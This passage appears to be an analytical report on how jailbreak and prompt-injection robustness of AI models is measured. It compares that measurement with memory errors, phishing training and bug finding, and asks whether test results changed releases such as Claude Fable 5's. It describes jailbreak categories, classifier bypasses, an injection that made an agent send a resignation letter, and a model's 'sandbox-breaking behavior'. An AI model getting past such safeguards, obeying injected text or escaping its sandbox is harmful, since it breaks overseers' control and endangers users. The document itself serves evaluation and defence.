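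Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Without jailbreaks, the models gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of requests about violent crime and 20.31% of requests for sexual content. With them, the rates were 16.67% and 17.67%. The plain requests are a useful baseline because the jailbreak rates alone would make the models' safeguards look about equally good in both areas and hide how much protection against violent crime the jailbreaks had removed.

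An earlier version of the test found a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn that the fall to 7.57 is not evidence of safer models, because they had changed the models, requests, attacks and judge. The average gap for the three smallest models was about 21 points, close to the earlier result. The overall figure was lower partly because three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. Those models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their replies.

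The average also depends on the choice of attacks. Attacks based on role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while several types that altered the wording or encoding of a request did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. A version of the test with more role-play attacks would therefore make the same models look less safe.

The judge is the weakest part of the test. When Maple and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on a separate set of replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all replies in the benchmark, even if every one had been safe. It flagged 18.65% of the replies to jailbreaks, so its error rates must have been different there, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Nobody can therefore use the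 published error rates to work out the true share of unsafe replies.

To limit the effect of such errors, MLCommons grades each model by dividing its rate by that of a fixed reference model. This cancels out errors that inflate every model's rate by the same proportion, but not errors that affect some models more than others. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may vary with the length and format of replies. They consider the judge good enough for broad grades, but did not publish each model's results for individual types of harm because they could not yet give reliable margins of error.

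MLCommons also keeps its attacks secret so that developers cannot train models to resist them specifically, which should keep the test useful for longer. Outside researchers can ask to examine the evidence under controlled conditions. But MLCommons plans to use a new judge, more attacks and a different selection of requests in the next version. Unless it runs some of the same models through both versions, readers will be no better able to measure progress between them than they were this time.

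### Which comparisons hold up

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best supported, because both models were given the same three tests in July and Opus 5 did better on all of them. With extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in operating a computer, and from 31.5% to 3.70% in browsing. The attacks came from a trained program in the first two tests and from professional red-teamers in the third, so a quirk of one kind of attacker is unlikely to explain all three falls. An attacker who adapted to Opus 5 could still narrow the gap.

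The wide lead of Claude models over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July is also hard to attribute to chance or small differences in settings. But it has not been checked as broadly, since it comes from one collection of attacks and the company that published the comparison makes the Claude models. The difference between Opus 5 at 2.0% and Mythos 5 at 2.6% is too small to guide a purchase. For a buyer who needs a coding agent, the results for coding may matter more than even a large difference in the overall rate.

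Trends over several years are the least reliable, because no test has stayed both unchanged and difficult. Developers can preserve some of the trend by rerunning the previous model whenever they change a test and publishing its old and new results together. In September, Anthropic reported new coding results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 without the old ones, which readers have to find in the July card. Without the new results, readers could easily have concluded that training had made Anthropic's newest coding agents much easier to hijack.

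## What measurement did for memory errors, phishing and software bugs

Tests of prompt injection are too new, and change too often, to show whether years of measurement help control a weakness. People have been counting memory errors, phishing and ordinary software bugs for much longer. Nobody has eliminated these either, so they are better comparisons than SQL injection, for which developers had a complete fix.

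### Memory errors in Android

A memory error happens when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, for example by storing 300 characters in a space reserved for 200. An attacker who supplies the extra characters can sometimes take control of the program. The programming languages C and C++ rely on programmers to avoid these errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them, either by rejecting the faulty program or stopping it before it does damage.

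In 2019, memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android. Google (2024) reported that the share had fallen to 24% by 2024, compared with about 70% across the industry. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that Android's share fell below 20% in 2025.

Around 2019, the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, without setting out to replace the old code. Google (2022) described the goal as shifting new development to safer languages over time. In Android 13, about 21% of new code in C, C++ and Rust was in Rust.

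One might expect this policy to take decades to work, since most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. It worked sooner because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Google describes the decline with age as exponential:

$$\text{density after } t \text{ years} = \text{initial density} \times e^{-t/\lambda}$$

Here density is the number of vulnerabilities per line of code, and $\lambda$ is their average lifetime. With a lifetime of 2.5 years, which is typical of Google's software, new code has about 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. A study of open-source programs found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4. Density falls as code ages because people keep finding and fixing flaws, and code that nobody changes gains no new ones. A team that writes its new code safely therefore stops adding memory errors while the number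 of old ones falls.

Google simulated a program that doubled in size every six years and took ten years to switch to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, memory errors fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code grew. Android's memory errors fell even more, perhaps because Google was also making its unsafe code safer in other ways. There is no version of Android that kept its old languages to compare against, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from the switch.

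Google said it switched because memory errors were becoming more costly and complex to deal with. It published its finding about the age of code in 2021, after the switch had begun, so the finding probably did less to start the policy than to justify leaving the old code alone, which made the policy feasible.

The share of memory errors can fall without phones becoming safer. If memory errors stayed at 100 a year while other vulnerabilities rose from 32 to 317, the share of memory errors would also fall from 76% to 24%. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2023, when unusually many vulnerabilities of all kinds were reported. The share of memory errors fell, but their number rose slightly.

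However, the number of memory errors also fell over the whole period. ThreatDown cites Google figures of 223 in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Google expected 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. If Google counted the same way throughout, other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, and the total fell by about half, a smaller percentage drop than in the share of memory errors.

These counts include only the flaws that somebody found, and they don't measure how many phones attackers broke into. They also weight every flaw equally. Google says that memory errors tend to be more severe than other vulnerabilities and that attackers are more likely to exploit them, so the danger may have fallen more than the total count did.

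The comparison between languages is stronger evidence that the switch helped. By late 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability. Google fixed it before release, and another Android protection would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is too few to give a precise rate, but even with four or five more, the Rust code would have had roughly 800 to 1,000 times fewer per line. People have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

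### Phishing exercises at a hospital

Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. Many employers measure the danger by sending their staff harmless imitations and counting the clicks. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining how to spot such emails. The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations run these exercises monthly. Such training is a multibillion-dollar business.

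Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), tested whether phishing training works. UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950 and sent them imitation phishing emails in eight months of 2023. Employees in the control group saw only an error page when they clicked. Each of the other four groups received a different kind of training, which was either general or about the email in question, and either a plain page or an interactive exercise.

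Trained employees clicked less often, but the average difference was only 1.7 percentage points. The table gives the click rates for seven of the ten emails:

| Subject of the email | Without training | With training (average of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
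| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training reduced the click rate from about 13.8% to 12.0%, averaged over all ten emails. An attacker might need only one click, and sending similar emails to 1,000 employees would produce about 120 instead of 138.

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Without a control group, a hospital that sent the holiday email in January and the Outlook email in June would have seen clicks fall from about 31% to 2% and might have credited its training. Some earlier studies reported falling click rates without comparing them with those of untrained staff. A 15-month study of 14,000 employees that made this comparison found no benefit from training and some evidence that it made things worse.

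One reason for the weak effect is that most people never saw the training, because only about 10% of employees clicked in a typical phishing exercise. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so the result does not show that forcing everyone to finish would help.

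Avoiding one email was also weak evidence that an employee would avoid the next. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end. If everyone had been equally likely to click, that share would have been nearly two thirds. The problem was therefore not confined to a few careless people whom the hospital could train individually.

The study counted clicks, not stolen passwords or medical records, and the hospital had set its filters to let the emails through, so the click rates do not measure how many real attacks would succeed. The study did show that such training, a popular remedy, is weak, which gives employers good reason to ask whether it is worth the staff's time. Measurement did not bring phishing under control in this case, and it is unclear how many employers have changed their policy as a result.

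### Does finding bugs leave fewer to find?

Companies pay people to find security flaws on the assumption that each one they fix leaves fewer for criminals. Eric Rescorla questioned this at a workshop in 2004. A published fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and many users are slow to install it. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, calculated that reporting a flaw reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

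$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability that a criminal would otherwise rediscover the flaw, $C_{priv}$ is the cost of attacks while only criminals know about it, and $C_{pub}$ is the cost of attacks after it becomes public. For example, if the secret attacks would cost a quarter as much as the public ones, the probability of rediscovery must be above 80%.

That probability depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has thousands and people find a few dozen a year, a criminal is unlikely to find the same ones. Finders would then have little effect on the total, and the rate of discovery would stay roughly constant. Rescorla looked for a decline in that rate in four operating systems and found no convincing evidence of one in three. The fourth, a version of Red Hat Linux, showed a decline that might have had other causes.

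Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), repeated the test with more careful data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities to the versions that introduced them and checked whether reports declined over time for the 87 that were already there when the study began in 1998. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of all the vulnerabilities present at the start by the end of the study, which would leave about 40 undiscovered.

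This decline is real, but its cause is less certain because Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking for flaws, how skilled they were or how long they spent. If people had searched half as hard in the second half of the study period, reports could have fallen by half without the remaining flaws becoming any harder to find. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

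In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added 1,630 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs had become more secure over time, although developers were not necessarily writing safer new code. Like the earlier studies, theirs could include only flaws that somebody had found.

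### What AI tools found in 2026

Firefox was one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, and in 2025 its developers fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month. According to figures that Willison reproduced, they fixed 423 in April 2026, more than the 258 they fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as highly severe, though an attacker would usually need to combine several to take over a computer.

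Some of the bugs fixed that spring were 15 or 20 years old. They had been in Firefox throughout the period that Shi and colleagues studied, but were missing from the data because nobody had found them. Google's estimates of how long vulnerabilities last also leave out undiscovered bugs. Old code may contain more flaws than its record suggests if people have already found the ones their tools could detect.

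Mozilla's leaders took the new discoveries as good news. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that when bugs are cheap to find, attackers who can spend months looking for a single one lose their advantage. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can find them all.

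The stock of undiscovered Firefox vulnerabilities had not run out by the autumn. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 security fixes in an October release. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported 81 vulnerabilities found by another model, some of which may be among the 167. The October figure is lower than the one for Firefox 150, but this is weak evidence that the vulnerabilities were running out, because Mozilla had moved to a faster release cycle in September and each release had less time to collect fixes.

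Mozilla has also changed how it officially counts vulnerabilities. In Firefox 150, it grouped 316 bugs found by its own teams under three public entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each such bug, and they warn that counts of these entries are not a reliable measure of security. Under the new rule, the same 316 bugs would add about a hundred times as many entries.

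Other programs have had similar surges. Root.cz's *Chrome díky AI opravil přes tisíc bezpečnostních chyb ve dvou vydáních* reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions together. Finding a bug doesn't help users until they have the fix, and a Microsoft manager said in May that AI was finding bugs faster than the company could fix them, according to a ProPublica investigation in Techdirt's *bug hunting* (2026).

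Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program in billions of devices. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), he proposed a way to tell whether a program is running out of flaws. If tools have found nearly all the old flaws, most newly found ones should be recent mistakes, so their average age should fall towards zero. This is a better test than counting reports because it depends less on how many people are looking. But the average age may rise before it falls, because a better tool can find old flaws that others missed. In April 2026, Stenberg saw no sign that the age of curl's newly found vulnerabilities was falling.

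Six months later, curl published a project record of 24 vulnerabilities with one release and rated only one of them as high severity. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, had found 18 of them. In August, after other AI systems had reported nothing further, AISLE had submitted 29 findings, of which 28 were valid. One of the vulnerabilities it found in curl was 25 years old. A different tool may therefore still find many problems after one tool stops finding any.

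The previous release had only nine security fixes, but part of the increase came from a pause in reporting. curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July so that its developers could rest, according to Stenberg's blog. Reports fell to almost nothing that month without any improvement in the program's security. The surge continued after the October release. Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October 2026 mentions another five confirmed vulnerabilities, and the next newsletter reports 13.

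Researchers could estimate how many flaws remain by running two tools separately on the same version of a program. If the first tool finds 100 flaws and the second finds 80, including 40 that the first also found, then the second tool has found 40% of the first tool's flaws. If it finds the same share of all flaws, its 80 are 40% of the total, so the program has about 200 in total. Tools built on similar models would probably find many of the same flaws, which would make this estimate too low.

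AI also changes the answer to Rescorla's question. Criminals who can search with similar tools are more likely to rediscover a flaw that somebody has kept secret. Automatic updates reduce the harm from attacks after a fix is released, and Mozilla keeps the details of many bugs private until most users have installed the fix. Both changes strengthen the case for finding and fixing flaws, even if nobody can yet show that the total number of flaws is close to zero.

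### How far the comparison with prompt injection goes

| Weakness | Remedy that removes the cause | Stable definition | Countable faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Safer languages for new code | Yes | Yes, once found |
| Phishing | None for the deception itself | Clicks are clear, but emails vary in difficulty | No |
| Software bugs in general | Only for some kinds | Reporting rules change | Yes, once found |
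| Prompt injection | None for the model, though design can rule out some actions | Varies between tests | No |

Measurement helped most in Android, where Google could compare vulnerability counts for code in different languages and choose which language to use next. The counts helped identify where a change would do the most good and whether it was working, though they did not make the code safer on their own. Measuring attacks on AI agents can help in the same way if developers record which tools and permissions the successful attacks used. In the tests of EvoSafeHarness, for example, a few types of risk accounted for about half of the remaining successful attacks, so a company could first restrict the actions involved in those.

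Mozilla has already used measurement this way. Several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the more privileged part of the browser. Mozilla stopped fixing these attacks one by one and made the objects unchangeable by default. When its AI tools later searched for ways out of the sandbox, their logs showed many attempts that failed because of this change, which a count of successful attacks would have missed.

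Language models have no close equivalent to the gradual improvement of old code. Most of a program can stay unchanged for years while people find and fix its flaws, and a correct fix usually removes a flaw for good. Retraining a model to stop an attack changes many of its weights at once and may leave variants of the attack working. The ordinary software around a model can still improve over time as old code does.

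Phishing resembles prompt injection more closely, because in both cases an attacker writes a message to manipulate its reader and the success rate depends heavily on the wording. The San Diego trial shows why testers should send the same attacks to agents with and without a defence. This is easier with agents than with employees, because a developer can give the same email to two copies of one agent, then reset both to clear the test from their memory.

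Training may protect models better than it protects staff. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of attacks in Anthropic's browser test fell by almost nine tenths, whereas phishing training prevented only about one click in eight. A developer can train a model on thousands of attacks, and the model cannot skip the training as staff can by closing the page after ten seconds.

Software can contain many undiscovered bugs even when developers are finding few. Firefox's developers fixed about 20 security bugs a month in 2025, and there was no sign in that record that a better tool could find hundreds more. Similarly, if an agent goes a year without a successful injection, its developer needs to know how hard people tried and with what tools before concluding that few working attacks remain.

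## Do measurements change release and deployment decisions?

Companies often publish test results on the day they release a model, but that timing does not show that the results influenced the release. Better evidence would be a limit the company set beforehand, or a decision it reversed after seeing a result.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software. It hoped to offer similar models to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. By June it had decided that its safeguards could do so, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two forms of one underlying model: Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for the existing partners, and Fable 5 for the public.

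Fable 5 relies heavily on its classifiers, which pass dangerous requests in areas such as hacking and biology to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past these safeguards, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of work. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

If the chance of finding a universal jailbreak were the same in every hour of testing, the rule of three would put it at no more than about 3 in 1,000 per hour, and finding one would take at least 330 hours on average. But the chance is unlikely to be constant. Ten hours of work by each of 100 people reveals little about what one of them could do in 1,000 hours, and the institute's quick progress suggests that some teams are much faster than others.

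Anthropic's announcement does not specify how many hours without a jailbreak the company required, or what result would have delayed the launch. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 1,000 hours influenced the decision or only accompanied it.

A test of the model's abilities had a more visible effect on deployment. Without special training, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised programs at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic cited this result to explain why blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons might no longer be enough. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions going to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifiers.

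### Three weeks offline

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around Fable 5's safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny published screenshots as evidence and claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after a refusal, which does not disable the classifiers.

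A different jailbreak led Anthropic to take the model offline. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the evening of 11 June about a method its researchers had found. At least five other companies also called. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after the launch.

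Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The published accounts give no success rate for their method. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access.

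Anthropic's objection is sound if the government required that no jailbreak ever work, since no current model would meet that standard. But the government did not publish a standard. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Officials may therefore have worried less about the flaws Amazon reported than about what the model could do if somebody found a broader jailbreak.

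Tests played a larger part in the model's return. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. The newsletter mtslive concluded in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that a task Haiku could complete was no sign of dangerous abilities. It still gave the government some benefit of the doubt, because the warning had seemed urgent and came from a trusted company.

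Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government reversed its decision after Anthropic produced new measurements, which is the best evidence in this case that measurements mattered. It is unclear how much they mattered, because neither side published a blocking rate that the classifier had to reach, and Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. Any of these promises may have helped end the ban.

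Other available numbers seem not to have influenced the decision. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that the security group 0DIN had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, a fall of 88% between the last two models. The Fable 5 jailbreaks came from known methods, and their count is a minimum because 0DIN had to stop testing when the model went offline. The total also counts trivial and dangerous jailbreaks equally, so an official deciding whether to withdraw a model would need more information.

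### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic did not deny that Amazon's method worked. It denied that the method was dangerous, and there was no accepted way to settle the question. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things and add up the results:

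- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools;
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn about it.

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but cannot lower it.

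Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today.

By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would presumably be CJS-0 too, because weaker models could produce the same results. The scale therefore supports the position Anthropic had taken in the dispute. That doesn't make it wrong, but governments have good reason to test it on cases where Anthropic has no stake. The first score also depends on which rival models the assessors test and how hard they try to reproduce the result.

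Anthropic has committed in advance to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cripple power grids. But the draft rating system does not specify at what level a developer should withdraw a model, or how many moderate jailbreaks would be as bad as a critical one. It also rates only jailbreaks that somebody has found, so a low score does not measure how likely people are to find a worse one.

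The scale also affects what later claims mean. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, released in September. A critical jailbreak must be universal and easy to discover and use, so a universal jailbreak that took months of expert work might not count.

### Blocking less without missing more

Every classifier has a boundary between the requests it allows and those it blocks. Moving it to block more requests catches more attacks but also produces more false positives. Anthropic deliberately places the boundary so that the classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. An attacker whose jailbreak only slightly misleads the classifier may then gain access to something harmless. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

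| Date in 2026 | Change in blocking | Evidence on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| June: Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |
| July: Fable 5 returns | More false positives in routine coding | Amazon's method blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August: Fable 5 update | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model | New classifier still generally detects harmful biology requests |
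| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session than Fable 5 | About as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | As robust as Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic |

Anthropic could reduce blocking by moving the boundary, training a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or deciding to permit more. For Fable 5.1, it did at least the last two. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes the 60% fall in blocking partly to a decision to let users search for software flaws, though not develop exploits for them. The 60% therefore does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

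Anthropic chose what it called a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. The comparison appears to be with Claude Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often. In one test with safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 wrote complete exploits for flaws in an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic said it added safeguards because of the model's performance in its hacking tests, which measured what the model could do and not how often the safeguards failed.

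Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, then spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards. It sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that the model had given only help that company policy allows. In four of the 11 sessions, the testers got a working exploit after also using a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as much unaided. Counting every session that ended in an exploit would give four failures instead of Anthropic's zero, so the result depends on a judgement about what Fable 5.1 contributed.

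In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that blocks had fallen by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. It gave no matching figure for how well the new safeguards resist attack, and the fall in blocks does not measure this. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and that the old classifier blocks 95 of them along with 50,000 harmless ones. If a new classifier blocks 22,500 harmless requests, total blocks fall by about 55% whether it catches 95 dangerous requests or only 50.

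Anthropic ran the same attack on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attack used a program that could make up to 400 calls to the model in each attempt and go back to an earlier point when the safeguards blocked it. A similar comparison of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 would show whether robustness stayed the same.

False positives probably influence developers more quickly than missed attacks do, because users complain when a model refuses to explain their blood test, while attackers who succeed have no reason to report it.

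### Atlas and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI updated its browser agent, Atlas, in December 2025 because OpenAI's automated attacker had found a new class of successful prompt injections. The company did not publish a success rate from before or after the update. When the news site TechCrunch asked whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, OpenAI declined to say.

Developers can often improve a product without knowing how often attacks succeed, because a single working attack is enough to show them what to fix. In OpenAI's test, for example, one attack got the agent to send a resignation letter. But a user deciding whether to let the agent work in a logged-in email account needs to know how often attacks still succeed, not just that OpenAI has fixed some of them.

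OpenAI may have had good reason not to publish a rate. Its attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot do, so the rate would have been hard to relate to real attacks. But publishing results for the old and new agents against the same attacks would have shown how much the update helped.

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who face unusually high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so a prompt injection can't use a live web request to send the user's data to an attacker. The setting also switches off some features for which OpenAI could not guarantee that data would be safe.

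Lockdown Mode, like other limits built into a system's design, protects data no matter how often injections succeed, but knowing the success rate would help most users decide whether the protection is worth the lost features. OpenAI also began to label certain features as carrying "elevated risk" and said it would remove a label once better security had reduced the risk enough for general use. To do that consistently, the company will have to decide how much the risk must fall, and the announcement contains no figure.

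### From attackers' effort to a limit on harm

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out how a hypothetical developer could use one to connect red teaming to decisions about an AI assistant. Their argument concerns misuse by the assistant's own users and has four main steps:

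1. Red-teamers try to get harmful help past the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort this takes.
2. An "uplift model" uses that estimate to calculate how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter, and so how much harm the assistant would add.
3. The developer compares the added harm with the level it considers acceptable.
4. After release, the developer repeats the calculation as new jailbreaks appear, and responds if the risk is becoming too high.

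A simplified version of the calculation is

$$\text{added harm per year} = N \times e^{-t/m} \times u \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of people who would try to misuse the assistant in a year, and $t$ is the hours it takes to get past the safeguards. The average person would spend $m$ hours before giving up. If patience follows an exponential distribution, $e^{-t/m}$ is the share of people who would persist long enough. For those who get through, $u$ is the increase in their chance of causing harm, and $c$ is the average harm if they succeed.

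Suppose 1,000 people would try, spending an average of 50 hours each, and the assistant raises their chance of success by two percentage points. If each success does £10 million of damage, the assistant would add £200 million of harm a year without safeguards. If red-teamers need 200 hours to get past the safeguards, the added harm falls to about £3.7 million a year, and a developer with a limit of £10 million could release the assistant. These figures are invented.

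Now suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that takes only 20 hours to use. The added harm rises to a yearly rate of about £134 million, or £2.6 million a week. The developer has about two and a half weeks to stop the jailbreak before the expected harm for the year passes £10 million. The developer can therefore use the red-teamers' measurement both to decide about release and to set a deadline for repairs, which a success rate alone would not allow.

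However, only one of the five inputs, the 200 hours, comes from testing the safeguards. The developer might ask experts to estimate the others, but nobody can easily observe how many people would attempt an attack or how soon they would give up. If would-be attackers were prepared to spend 100 hours on average instead of 50, the added harm would be £27 million and the assistant would fail the test, and more red teaming would not establish which average is right.

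The 200 hours also involve judgement, because the developer has to choose testers as skilled and determined as real attackers, and tasks that resemble real attacks. The deadline is useful only if the developer finds out about the jailbreak, and an attacker may keep it secret. The £10 million limit is a moral and political choice about how much harm to accept in return for the assistant's benefits.

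Writing the argument down still helps, because a critic who thinks attackers are more patient can change that one number and check whether the conclusion still holds. Anthropic's reasoning at the launch of Fable 5 resembled part of such an argument. The company aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely, and it began keeping records of conversations for 30 days to help with this. But the launch announcement did not estimate the remaining harm or set a limit for it, so critics had no number to dispute.

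In November 2026, OpenAI adopted safety cases for its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Measurements formally enter the decision at these reviews, and their influence will depend on whether the reviewers decide beforehand which results would make them refuse approval.

### Acceptable risk in European law

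Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks until they can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they cannot eliminate, and give users the information they need.

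The article does not demand zero risk, so a system with a weakness like prompt injection can still comply. Providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. For example, a provider of a recruitment tool could decide before testing what share of hidden instructions in CVs may succeed, and would have to justify that figure.

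But the Act sets no numerical limit like the aviation regulators' one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For most high-risk uses, the provider also assesses its own system's compliance, although regulators can challenge that assessment later. Two recruitment companies with the same success rate could reach opposite conclusions under Article 9. An ordinary email assistant may not count as high-risk.

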